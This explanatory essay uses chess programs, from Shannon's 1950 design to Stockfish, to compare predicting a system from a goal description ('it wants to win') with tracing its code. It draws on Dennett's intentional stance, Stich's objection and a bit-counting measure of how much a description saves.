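# When "It Wants to Win" Is a Good Explanation of a Chess Program and Other Search-Based Systems

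## How a chess program chooses a move, and three ways to predict it

A search-based system is a program that chooses an action by examining possible sequences of actions and comparing where they lead. Chess programs are the best-known example, and many route planners work the same way. People often predict a chess program's move by saying that it "wants to win" and expecting a move that helps it win. This is a goal description, a statement of what a system wants and believes, which yields predictions if we assume the system acts sensibly. Another way to predict the program is tracing, which means following its computation step by step or running an exact copy of it.

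A position from a very short game in Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) shows the two methods at work. White picked legal moves at random, and the game began 1. g3 e5 2. d3 Bc5 3. Bd2 Qf6 4. Nc3. Black's queen on f6 and bishop on c5 both attack the pawn on f2, next to the white king, and White's own pieces block every square the king could escape to. A chess program playing Black would have 43 legal moves here.

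Two people try to predict which move the program will play. The first is a programmer with a copy of the code, who works through its instructions on paper and, after a very long time, arrives at one move. The second is a chess player who has never seen the code and asks which move is best. Within a few seconds, the player sees that Black should capture on f2, which is checkmate. But either the queen or the bishop can make that capture, and both give mate. Shannon took with the queen. "It wants to win" gives no reason to expect one capture over the other, but the programmer's trace includes the code's rule for choosing between moves with equal scores.

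### Listing moves and scoring positions

The program starts by listing its legal moves. Shannon's design has a small routine for each kind of piece. The bishop's routine steps outward along each diagonal, adds every empty square to the list, adds a capture if it meets an enemy piece, and stops there. Another routine tries each listed move on the machine's internal board and discards any that would leave its own king in check. These routines are enough to play legal chess very badly, as the random player in Shannon's game did.

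To do better, the program builds a tree. It takes each of its moves in turn, lists the opponent's replies, lists its own answers to those replies, and so on. Chess programmers call one move by one side a ply. Shannon estimated that a player typically has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possible sequences and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one of these sequences every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. So except near the end of a game, the program has to stop at unfinished positions and compare those.

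It compares them with an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Shannon offered one as an illustration. If P is the position and Δ means White's count minus Black's, it comes to this:

f(P) = 200 Δkings + 9 Δqueens + 5 Δrooks + 3 (Δbishops + Δknights) + Δpawns − 0.5 Δweaknesses + 0.1 Δmobility + …

The weaknesses are pawns badly placed in any of three ways, such as two on the same file, and mobility is the number of legal moves available. The dots stand for further terms that Shannon left out. If White has won a rook for a knight and a pawn, and nothing else differs, the score is 5 − 3 − 1 = +1. The king counts for 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else combined. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates.

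The formula is badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. When White captures a queen and Black is about to recapture, White is nine points ahead for only one ply. Shannon therefore wanted programs to apply the formula only in quiet positions, and to keep searching through captures and checks until they reached one.

### Carrying the scores back

To choose a first move from the scores at the ends of the lines, the program must account for the opponent, who chooses half of the moves along the way. The standard method is minimax, which works backwards from the ends of the tree on the assumption that White always picks the move with the highest score and Black always picks the one with the lowest. In a tree two plies deep, where P_ij is the position after White's move i and Black's reply j, White chooses the i that maximises the minimum of f(P_ij) over all j.

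Here is such a tree with three moves for White and three replies to each. Shannon's diagram has the same shape and the same values in the last column. The other scores here are illustrative.

| White's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Value carried back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| B | +8 | −7 | +2 | −7 |
| C | −6 | +9 | 0 | −6 |

The highest score in the table is the +9 under move C, but White gets it only if Black blunders. Against best play, C is worth −6, B is worth −7 and A is worth +1, so the program plays A. A deeper search keeps alternating between minimum and maximum, one layer per ply.

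Much of this work is unnecessary, and alpha-beta pruning skips it. The program tracks two numbers: alpha, the score White can already guarantee, and beta, the score to which Black can already limit White. In the example, alpha is +1 after the program has searched move A. The first reply to move B scores +8, which doesn't rule B out. The second scores −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or less whatever the third reply scores. That is worse for White than the +1 from A, so the program skips the third reply. The first reply to move C scores −6, which is also below +1, so the program skips the other two. It evaluates six positions instead of nine and chooses the same move.

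Alpha-beta pruning always returns a move as good as full minimax would, because it drops only branches that cannot affect the result. How much work it saves depends on the order in which it examines moves. If the program had examined C first, then B, then A, it would have needed eight evaluations. With 30 moves at every turn and a depth of four plies, the full tree has 810,000 end positions, but a program that always tried the best move first would need to score only 1,799 of them. Programmers therefore put a good deal of effort into guessing which moves to try first.

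The programmer can now work out which piece will capture, which the chess player could not. Shannon's move-listing routine goes through the board square by square. If it reads row by row from White's side, it reaches the bishop on c5 before the queen on f6. A program that scores all checkmates alike will then capture with the bishop if it keeps the first of two equal moves, or with the queen if it lets the later move replace the earlier. Shannon also suggested having the machine choose at random between moves of nearly equal value, so that an opponent could not win the same game twice. Even a perfect trace of the code then gives only the odds of each move, unless the programmer also knows the random numbers.

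### Stockfish

Modern programs keep this basic structure but change almost all the details. Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop in public, is stronger than any human player even on old hardware, according to the release notes for Stockfish 18 (2026). It replaces Shannon's formula with a small neural network, a function whose many numerical settings come from training on examples. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network assigns a value to a position and an alpha-beta search uses that value to find a move. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network". A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the program recalculates only the affected parts of the network, and an evaluation takes less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor. The developers trained the network for the newest version, Stockfish 19 (2026), on hundreds of billions of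 positions.

Stockfish's search also differs from the textbook kind. According to its FAQ, the program searches to depth one, then depth two, then depth three, and uses rules of thumb at each stage to decide where to spend its time. It drops moves that seem unpromising, searches doubtful ones less deeply, and follows important ones, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, these shortcuts can change the search's result. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered on average about 1.5 moves per ply out of the 20 to 40 available. The developers accept that Stockfish therefore overlooks some short checkmates until it reaches high depths, though plain minimax would have found them at lower ones. Someone who predicted from "it wants to win" that Stockfish would go straight for a short mate would sometimes be wrong because of these pruning rules.

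No one could trace such a program by hand. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions per second. A person checking one position per second without sleeping would need almost sixteen years to retrace one second of its work. In practice, anyone would run a copy instead, which is far easier, but the copy must be the same version, with the same settings and thinking time. Even then, when several processor threads share the search, small timing differences can lead two copies to different moves.

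### Dennett's three stances

Shannon had already remarked that the designer could in principle calculate the machine's every move but in practice would never have the time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a general account of prediction on this difference between principle and practice. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) takes the chess-playing computer as its main example and describes three strategies an opponent could use to predict its moves. Dennett calls these strategies stances.

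Someone taking the physical stance predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. They would trace the electrical energy from the keyboard through every circuit until the printer typed a move. Dennett thought this would work in principle but called it "a pointless and herculean labor". People use the physical stance on computers mostly when something has broken, and the prediction is then easy. For example, they can predict that a machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

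Predicting a move from the design stance requires knowing how the system is designed to work, which for a computer includes its program. We assume that each part does its job and work out what the system will do. The parts can be routines that generate moves and test their consequences, units that multiply and divide, or individual transistors. Tracing a program through its code is an example of prediction from the design stance. Such predictions fail when the machine malfunctions, because the code describes only what a working machine does.

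Someone using the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what is most rational given its goals, constraints and information. This requires no knowledge of the system's wiring or code. In chess, the goals are checkmate and the lesser aims that lead to it, the constraints are the rules, and the information is at least the current arrangement of the pieces. The chess player who expected a capture on f2 was using this stance, and so is anyone who expects a mouse with a cat on its left and cheese on its right to go right. A goal description is what one writes down when taking the intentional stance toward a particular system.

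Dennett acknowledged that such predictions can easily fail. The predictor may have the goals or the information wrong. More than one move may serve the goals equally well, as with the two mates on f2. The predictor may play worse than the machine, which was an occasional problem in 1971 and is now normal for anyone facing Stockfish. Finally, a weakness in the design may keep the machine from playing the best move. Someone using the intentional stance cannot predict that kind of failure, just as someone using the design stance cannot predict a blown fuse.

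Dennett defended the intentional stance on practical grounds. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict from the code, and treating them as sensible opponents worked often enough to be useful. The best stance depends on the job. The intentional stance suits someone playing against the program, the design stance someone improving it, and the physical stance someone repairing the machine. Dennett set aside the worry that a computer does not really have beliefs and desires, because we can call them information stores and goal specifications instead without changing the calculation.

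A more serious objection, which Dennett largely accepts, comes from the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner. He suspected that talk of beliefs and desires explains nothing because it is too easy to fit to whatever happens. Dennett agrees that the intentional stance assumes rationality and so cannot explain it. He calls this assumption a "loan of intelligence", and thinks we must eventually explain the intelligence by finding a mechanism that works without a little reasoner inside. For a chess program, programmers have already supplied much of that mechanism, with move lists, an evaluation function and minimax. Dennett also says that when a system turns out to be less rational than assumed, the predictor has to keep adding exceptions, until it is simpler to drop the assumption of rationality and predict from the design instead.

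### What the short description loses

A description is coarse-grained when it groups different cases together. "Black mates on f2" covers two moves. "Stockfish will beat this club player" covers a vast number of possible games, and a spectator can be nearly certain of it without being able to guess a single move. Someone following a trace, by contrast, reaches the result only by going through every move.

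A lossy description is shorter than the full record because it omits some details or gets them wrong, as a compressed photograph does. "It wants to win" omits which piece captures on f2, and it wrongly predicts Stockfish's play in positions where the program overlooks a short mate. Dennett's later paper *Real Patterns* is about this tradeoff between brevity and error. An error rate that would not bother a casual opponent might be unacceptable to someone who has to certify how a system will behave.

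A goal is not the only short description that can predict the program's move. In Shannon's position, Black has exactly two captures, and they are also the only two mating moves. The rule "capture whenever you can" therefore predicts the same moves as "it wants to win". The capture rule is a rule description, meaning that it states directly which output follows which input, without mentioning a goal. One position like this cannot distinguish the two descriptions, however well the program plays it. A goal description is justified if it predicts well for the effort it takes to use, predicts better than simpler descriptions such as the capture rule, could have turned out wrong, and holds over a stated range of conditions.

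## Turning "it wants to win" into predictions that can fail

On its own, "it wants to win" cannot turn out wrong. If a program gives away its queen, an observer can call the move a deep sacrifice, an oversight or a sign of weak play, and all three fit the phrase. The observer has to settle several other things before making a prediction that the next move could prove wrong.

To predict a program's moves from "it wants to win", we have to specify the goal more precisely, because chess games can also end in draws. Suppose a program can repeat the position and draw for certain, or avoid the repetition and have a 40 percent chance of winning and a 60 percent chance of losing. Tournaments give one point for a win and half a point for a draw. A program that maximises its expected points takes the draw, because the gamble is worth only 0.4 points. A program that counts only wins takes the gamble,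 though people would say that both programs want to win.

The predictor also needs a list of the system's options. In chess these are mostly the legal moves, which depend on the game's history as well as the current position. For example, a king that has moved can no longer castle, even if it has returned to its starting square. Some programs can also resign or offer a draw.

Predictions also depend on what the system knows. In his chapter "True Believers", which *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes, Dennett advises crediting a system with all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. For a chess program, those truths include the rules and the current position, but they may not include the earlier moves. A program that receives only the current position cannot detect that its next move would produce a position for the third time, so it may let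 the opponent claim a draw in a game it was winning. As the essay points out, Dennett's rule of thumb also leaves out false beliefs, so whoever makes the prediction has to add those separately.

The last two entries in the description are competence and span. Competence is how reliably the system finds moves that serve its goal. The span is how much play the forecast covers, which may be the next move or the whole game. One bad move can refute a forecast about the next move, but a forecast about the result can't be tested until the game ends.

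### Dennett's ranking recipe

With these entries in place, a predictor can forecast a chess computer's move using a short procedure from Dennett's *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007). The predictor lists the legal moves, usually several dozen, ranks them from the wisest to the most self-defeating, and predicts that the computer will play the top one. Dennett thinks even a predictor who plays worse than the computer can almost always cut the list to four or five moves.

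In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) estimates that the intentional stance "can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves". That would leave three of the 30 moves in Shannon's typical list. The figure is a rough impression, and Dennett offers no data for it.

Dennett included the word "only" to answer an objection. The philosopher R. A. Sharpe had complained that Dennett made too much of prediction. Sharpe said that Proust's novels show us how various people's lives can be, and that prediction is of no great importance in any of them. Dennett says the philosopher Jerry Fodor had raised a similar objection, and he gives both the same answer. He agrees that people are interesting because they are unpredictable, and chess because we can't foresee the opponent's move. But in both cases the surprise stands out against a great deal that we do foresee. A chess player who is unsure which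 of three moves is coming has already dismissed the other 27 without noticing.

That reply shows that the stance has predictive content, though using it to forecast a single move usually yields only a shortlist. If the three remaining moves seem equally likely, the predictor will name the right one a third of the time, compared with one time in thirty by guessing at random.

### A forced recapture and a quiet position

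The ninety percent is an average over very different positions. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. d4 exd4 4. Nxd4 Nxd4, Black has just captured a knight. White has 35 legal moves, but only Qxd4 recaptures, and the other 34 leave White a piece down without compensation. The recipe therefore eliminates 97 percent of the moves, and a predictor could reasonably be 99 percent sure of Qxd4. Dennett calls a move like this forced, because any competent player would have the same overwhelming reason to recapture.

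A move that the rules force is a different case. After 1. e4 d6 2. d4 e5 3. dxe5 dxe5 4. Qxd8+, Black's only legal move is to take the queen with the king. "It wants to win" predicts that move correctly, but because "it wants to lose" and "it picks legal moves at random" predict the same move, the success is not evidence for any of the three.

In the quiet position after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bc4 Bc5, White has 33 legal moves. Seven of them lose a bishop or a knight for at most a pawn. The recipe rules those out, leaving 26. An experienced player could name about five likely moves: castling, c3, d3, Nc3 and b4. Because b4 offers a pawn for faster development, a beginner using the recipe might well have ruled it out as a blunder. Even the experienced player has little reason to give any one move more than a 30 or 40 percent chance, unless they know the program's habits.

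The quiet position is the better test here, even though the goal description gives a sharper forecast in the recapture position. In the recapture position, Qxd4 is White's only capture, so the rule "capture whenever you can" predicts it as firmly as "it wants to win" does. In the quiet position, White has two captures, Bxf7+ and Nxe5, and both lose a piece. The capture rule predicts that the program will play one of them, while the goal description rules out both. Castling would therefore refute the capture rule, even though the goal description predicts it only as one of several likely moves.

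### Predicting the result without the moves

A spectator who narrows each move to three equally likely candidates and picks one will guess about 13 of 40 moves correctly. The chance of guessing all 40 is about one in 10^19. Yet the same spectator may be nearly certain who is going to win.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what this certainty consists of. He believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is a highly intelligent chess player, but he cannot guess Kasparov's moves. He then imagines Kasparov playing Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels of skill apart. He can only guess that each player will make the best move he can find himself, so in any given position he makes the same guess for both. If his belief about Kasparov had to show up in guesses about single moves,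 it would have no content.

He answers that the belief lets him predict the result. He expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov. He can't say which one, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against the belief.

A companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), explains why a weaker player can't always predict a stronger player's moves. Anyone who could would be able to play those moves in their own games, and would then be just as strong. A weaker player's forecasts must therefore be uncertain about some moves, but even a beginner can be confident that Kasparov won't walk into an obvious mate.

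A spectator's uncertainty about a strong player's moves differs from uncertainty about a roll of dice. Suppose a weak spectator watching Kasparov gives a combined 5 percent chance on every turn to moves that lose a piece, because the spectator can't see that they lose it. A player who chose moves by rolling dice with those odds would get through 40 moves without such a blunder only about 13 percent of the time, while Kasparov would almost always do so. The spectator's odds for each move may be sensible, but treating them as independent from one move to the next gives a badly wrong forecast of the game.

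A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar contrast between Kasparov and a pinball machine. If we know the odds that the ball goes left or right at each point, we can work out where it will end up, but odds on each of Kasparov's choices don't give us the result. This is true of odds that an outsider can supply. Someone who knew the real odds of each move in every position, for both a program and its opponent, could calculate the odds of a win as they would for the pinball machine. But they would be tracing the program, and wouldn't need to assume that it wants to win.

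Result forecasts have a weakness of their own, which is that they depend on how strong both players are. Chess organisations measure strength with Elo ratings, which they calculate from past results. In the standard formula, a player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. When the ratings are equal, the formula gives 0.5, and the fact that both players want to win does nothing to improve on that.

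The formula contains no goals. If a rating would have given the same forecast, then a correct prediction that Stockfish will beat a club player is weak evidence that "it wants to win" is a good description of Stockfish. Unlike a rating, the goal specifies which final positions count as success and helps explain why a particular move might lead to one. To get credit for that, the predictor also has to make some forecasts about moves.

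### Stich's objection: which mistakes?

The ranking recipe predicts the best move, and real systems often play something else. Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a paper that first appeared in 1981, argues that Dennett's approach is no help in those cases. Dennett's intentional systems believe what they ought to believe, including everything that follows from their other beliefs, and they act rationally. An ideally rational system never miscalculates, so we can't predict a system's miscalculations by describing it as ideally rational.

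Stich's simplest example is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him the wrong change. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, we first look for something the person didn't know or a goal we had misjudged, and only later question their rationality. Stich replies that we assume the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat his customer out of two cents. Similarly, we easily understand an astronaut who sends a spacecraft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window.

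Stich also thinks we have a fairly good sense of which mistakes to expect. He imagines a safety engineer, Oscar, who fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. Oscar's data implied the danger, but nobody could have worked this out until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later, so we excuse him. Otto, a junior employee, has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. He sees it flash, does nothing, and later explains that evacuating never occurred to him. We don't believe him, and start looking for a hidden motive. Stich draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine to explain the difference. We understand other people by imagining ourselves in their position, and we know that we make mistakes like Oscar's but not like Otto's.

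Dennett replies that perfect rationality is only the predictor's starting assumption. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes him as saying that one then "revises downward as circumstances dictate". The system only has to be rational enough to reach the few conclusions that matter to what it is about to do, not to believe everything that follows from its beliefs. Where the irrationality goes deeper, Dennett accepts that there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes, and he doesn't expect the intentional stance to work.

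This leaves open how far down to revise, and in which direction. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, suggest that we can often find the answer by observation. Some chess players reliably fall for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. An opponent who has noticed this can set a fork and predict that it will work, without knowing what is wrong with the player's planning. Prediction doesn't generally require people to be perfectly logical. Fodor and Lepore say that if people drew an obvious conclusion from their beliefs only 87 percent of the time, knowing their beliefs would still help us predict what they do.

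### A program that looks three plies ahead

We can test these positions with a simple program, because we know exactly what it will overlook. Suppose it searches every line to the same fixed depth, adds up the material at the end using Shannon's piece values, and picks its move by minimax. It is playing Black in a well-known trap, after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 d6 3. Bc4 Bg4 4. Nc3 g6 5. Nxe5. White's knight has taken a pawn and left the white queen exposed to the bishop on g4. If Black takes the queen, White plays 6. Bxf7+, the black king has only one legal move, to e7, and 7. Nd5 is checkmate.

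The table shows how the program scores the capture of the queen at different depths. The score is Black's material minus White's at the end of the line that minimax selects.

| Depth in plies | How the line ends | Score for Black | Does the program take the queen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black has won the queen | +8 | Yes |
| 2 | White has captured the bishop in return | +5 | Yes |
| 3 | White has given check on f7 and the king has moved to e7 | +7 | Yes |
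| 4 | Checkmate | Lost | No |

A strong player who applies Dennett's recipe without revising it will predict that Black declines the queen. That prediction is wrong every time for a program that searches three plies. Stich is right so far, because assuming that the program plays well doesn't let the player foresee the failure or work out that searching a fourth ply would prevent it.

But with Dennett's downward revision, a goal description can predict bad moves too. Once the predictor adds that the program searches three plies ahead and counts only material, they can rank the moves again and be confident that it will blunder by taking the queen. The revised description also predicts another kind of blunder. The third ply is the program's own move, so the program counts a capture there as pure gain, even if the opponent can recapture. It may therefore let the opponent take a knight for nothing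 because its search ends with its queen capturing a protected rook.

The revision needs the number three, which no theory of rational play will supply. The predictor can read it in the code, which means borrowing from the design stance, or infer it by watching the program fall into a few traps of different lengths, as Fodor and Lepore suggest. Either way the description gets longer, which is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on missed predictions than it adds.

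Stich's own method does badly on this program. A club player who imagines being in its position will overestimate it in some positions and underestimate it in others. Many club players know this trap and would expect any decent opponent to avoid it. Yet they sometimes overlook a forced mate in two moves, which takes three plies and which the program always finds. Its mistakes depend on the number of plies and have little to do with what people find obvious. Stronger engines have less regular blind spots. Stockfish's pruning, for example, can make it miss short mates. Even Shannon's design, which keeps searching through captures and checks, could have found the mate on d5 from a nominal depth of three.

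### Writing the description down first

The claim that the program wants material and can't see far ahead is much more valuable if it is written down before the program takes the queen, since anyone can say it afterwards. The template below has one line for each thing that the predictor might otherwise adjust after seeing the move. It is filled in for the three-ply program, and the target numbers are only illustrations.

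| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The three-ply program, in one named version with fixed settings |
| Goal | To win, with a draw worth half a win |
| Options | All legal moves; it can't resign or offer a draw |
| Information | The rules, the current position and every earlier move |
| Competence | Finds the line that is best in material after three plies; sees nothing beyond that |
| Test positions | 100 positions from real games in which the side to move can win material within three plies, leaving out any with a single legal move |
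| Move forecast | The program's move is on the predictor's shortlist of three about 80 times in 100 |
| Result forecast | About 75 points from 100 games against a version that searches one ply |
| Expected mistake | Takes the queen in the trap above |
| What counts as failure | Fewer than 70 moves on the shortlist, fewer than 65 points, or declining the queen |

The predictor writes out the shortlists for all 100 positions before running the program. The failure line allows for bad luck. If the true rate is 80 percent and the positions are independent, fewer than 70 hits will occur less than once in a hundred such tests. The predictor also judges the three forecasts separately, because one can fail while another succeeds. For example, a program might score 75 points while rarely playing the listed moves, in which case the predictor was right about its strength but wrong about how it chooses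 moves.

If the program declines the queen, the competence entry is wrong, and the predictor can't save the description by saying that the program must have sensed danger. The predictor may change "three plies" to "four", but the positions that prompted the change can't count as evidence for it, so the new description has to be tested on new positions.

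## Counting what the description saves and what it gets wrong

To judge whether an addition such as "it looks three plies ahead" is worth its extra words, we need to measure the words and the errors they prevent in the same unit. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett uses the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. His subject is whether beliefs are real, but he starts with the easier question of when a pattern in a set of black and white dots is real.

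### The bar code

Dennett shows six pictures, which he calls frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all six. It prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, which produces five black bars, and it adds a chosen amount of random noise. In the cleanest frame the bars are almost perfect, and they still show in the two frames with 25 percent noise. In the noisiest frame nobody can see any bars, and readers have to take his word that the same program made it.

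Suppose someone wants to send a frame to a friend who will print an exact copy. They can report the colour of every dot in order, which takes 900 bits. This record, the bit map, works for any frame, including pure noise. Or they can write "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88, …". According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody finds that description. He builds on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random when no description of it is shorter than the series itself.

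Dennett doesn't calculate how long the shorter descriptions would be, but we can. If noise reverses each dot with probability p, the best code for the exceptions needs an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per dot. The table multiplies this by 900 and then adds 30 bits for stating the bar pattern itself. The 30 is an assumption, since the true figure depends on the language that the sender and receiver share.

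| Noise | Wrong dots, on average | Bits for the exceptions | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 103 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 760 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 930 |

At 1 percent noise the description is about a ninth as long as the bit map. At 25 percent it still saves 140 bits. At 50 percent it is longer than the bit map, because listing the exceptions takes as many bits as the bit map itself and describing the pattern takes another 30. With these figures the saving disappears at about 39 percent noise.

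Getting the exceptions down to 730 bits requires a good code. A plain list of the wrong dots takes almost ten bits per dot, or about 2,200 bits at 25 percent noise. Someone who tried only the plain list would conclude that the frame contained no bar code. They would be wrong by Dennett's definition, because a shorter description exists whether or not they find it.

A sender could also shorten the message to "frame D". Dennett replies that this works only if the friend already has the six frames. A system with a name for every possible 900-dot frame would need names as long as the bit map. "It wants to win" is short partly for the same reason, since it tells people little unless they know chess. The comparison is still fair if the rival descriptions rely on the same knowledge, as they usually do. Even the forecast that every legal move is equally likely requires knowing the rules.

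People often don't need an exact copy. For some purposes "bar code with 25 percent noise" is enough, and two frames with different wrong dots then count as the same pattern. Goal descriptions are usually lossy in this way. Someone who says that a program wants to win, and that its move will be on a shortlist about nine times in ten, has given both a pattern and a noise level.

### Jones and Brown place their bets

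Dennett judges lossy descriptions by imagining two people who bet on the next dot. Jones uses the plain bar code, expects many errors, and takes only odds that allow for them. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a much more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5 percent of the time. Brown tells Jones that the simple pattern is a mere appearance. Jones answers that he is getting just as rich, or perhaps richer, because his forecasts take so little work that he can place more bets.

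Suppose Jones is wrong 25 percent of the time and both men can bet at even odds. To make his money grow as fast as possible in the long run, Jones should stake half of it on each bet, which doubles it about every 5.3 bets. Brown should stake 90 percent, which doubles his about every 1.4 bets. Brown's money grows 3.8 times as fast per bet, so Jones gets rich faster if he can place four bets in the time Brown needs for one. The growth rate in doublings per bet is 1 − H(p), which is also the number of bits per dot that a pattern saves compared with the bit map, before subtracting the bits needed to state the pattern.

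So both patterns are real, and which one to use depends on the user. The factors Dennett lists are how quickly and reliably we can spot the simple pattern, how dangerous errors are, and how much effort we can spare. Engineers make this choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday calculations. Dennett even allows that two descriptions of a person could disagree on important predictions without either ever proving better.

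The philosopher of science James McAllister denies that brevity can tell us which patterns are real. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026), he observes that we can write any set of data as the sum of any pattern and a remainder. Oceanographers do this with sea height. A simple ellipsoid reflects the Earth's rotation and leaves a large remainder, while more complicated patterns reflect uneven gravity, tides and currents, and leave a smaller one.

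McAllister's main argument starts with an experiment in which some cause produces pattern P, while another pattern, Q, has no cause. In the first set of data, P gives the shortest description. We then change the other causes at work, and so the noise, until Q gives the shortest description, even though the cause of P is still operating exactly as before. McAllister also rejects a stricter test by the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, which rules out a pattern if a more economical one predicts the same data. He says that this test allows only one real pattern in each set of data, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one. He concludes that every pattern has an equal claim to be real.

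The first part of this argument applies to chess. For the same program, the capture rule can match "it wants to win" on one set of positions and fail on another. The number of bits saved therefore depends on the positions as well as the program, and anyone who reports it should name the set of positions used. Still, someone predicting the program's moves doesn't have to accept McAllister's conclusion about reality. He objects to letting our tolerance for noise decide what the world contains, but accepts that we may choose a pattern to work with because it suits us.

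### A chess player made of cells

Dennett's next example is closer to a chess program. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. Time moves in steps, and the same rule applies to every cell at each step. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step. Otherwise it is off. Anyone who applies the rule to every cell can predict the grid's future perfectly.

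People who watch the game soon find quicker ways to predict it. Five cells in a certain arrangement make a glider, which regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Another arrangement, called an eater, destroys a glider that runs into it and then repairs itself. If we know about gliders and eaters, we can predict what a large arrangement will do without working through its cells, although stray debris may make the prediction wrong.

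Parts like these are enough to build a universal Turing machine, which can run any computer program, including one that plays chess. Dennett quotes an estimate by the writer William Poundstone that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal Turing machine would need about 10^13 cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across.

Dennett imagines such a pattern playing chess against itself. An observer who predicts it cell by cell might have to follow 10^13 cells through 100,000 steps to reach the next move. Those 10^18 updates would take a computer about 32 years at a billion updates per second. An observer who knows which groups of cells stand for which pieces and moves can read off the position, think of a good move, and predict the stream of gliders that stands for it. This takes perhaps a minute, but the prediction can fail if the program plays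 badly or if debris drifts in and breaks the machine during the game.

The observer's key for reading cells as chess moves is part of the description, so we have to count its length too. In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse makes the key the main test, arguing that when a system really has a pattern, a short program can interpret the system. For the chess machine, one fixed key would work for every move of every game. Someone who wanted to find a good game of chess in randomly flickering cells could also write a key, but it would need a new entry for each move. With 30 legal moves to choose from, each entry would take about 4.9 bits, as much as writing down the move itself, so the interpretation would save nothing.

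### What a shortlist is worth

We can apply the same count to an ordinary chess program. If a forecast gives probability q to what happens, we count −log₂ q bits. That is one bit for an event forecast at 50 percent, two bits at 25 percent, and zero bits for an event forecast with certainty.

Take a made-up program that always has 30 legal moves. A predictor who treats them all as equally likely pays log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits, for every move. A second predictor uses "it wants to win" to draw up a shortlist of three. They give the shortlist 90 percent, or 30 percent for each move on it, and divide the other 10 percent among the remaining 27 moves. A hit then costs 1.74 bits and a miss costs 8.08. If the program's move is on the list 90 percent of the time, the average cost is

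0.9 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 8.08 = 2.37 bits.

Over a game of 40 moves, the second predictor saved about 101 bits compared with chance, so it assigned the moves of a typical game about 10^30 times the probability they would have by chance.

| Forecast | How often the move is on the list | Bits per move | Bits saved in 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 moves equally likely | No list | 4.91 | 0 |
| 90% on a list of three | 90% | 2.37 | 101 |
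| 90% on a list of three | 50% | 4.91 | 0 |
| 50% on a list of three | 50% | 4.17 | 29 |
| 90% on a list of six | 90% | 3.25 | 66 |

In the third row, the predictor's list of three includes the actual move half the time, which is good, since a random list would include it only a tenth of the time. But the predictor saves nothing compared with chance because its stated confidence was 90 percent. At that confidence, each hit saves 3.17 bits and each miss loses the same amount, so at a 50 percent hit rate they cancel out. At 40 percent, the predictor would do about 25 bits worse than chance over the game. The fourth row uses the same list with an accurate confidence of 50 percent and saves 29 bits. Before we reject a goal description for predicting badly, we should check whether the goal is wrong or only the stated confidence.

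The last row allows for a longer shortlist. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, guesses that perhaps half a dozen moves have any merit in a typical chess position. With six moves on the list instead of three, the saving falls by about a third.

To find out whether the description is worth having, we subtract its length from the bits it saves. A simple code for English, with 26 letters and a space, uses 4.75 bits per character, so "it wants to win" takes 71 bits. At 2.54 bits saved per move, the description has saved more than its length by the 29th move. A fuller description, with entries for options, competence and so on, might run to 900 characters, or about 4,300 bits. It would take about 42 games to save that many bits.

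We can judge a revision in the same way. Adding "It looks three plies ahead" takes 124 bits. If it raises the share of moves on the shortlist from 50 to 90 percent, and the predictor states the right confidence each time, it saves 1.80 bits per move, so it is worth adding for anyone who will predict more than 68 moves. An exception for one odd move in one game could take as many bits and never be useful again.

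Bits measure how surprising an error is, not how much harm it does. If the program plays a move outside the shortlist, the predictor loses 8.08 bits whether the move is good or gives away the queen. Someone who has to certify that a program never makes a certain kind of mistake should count those mistakes separately, because the description could save 101 bits per game even if the program made one in every game.

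### Length, time and knowledge

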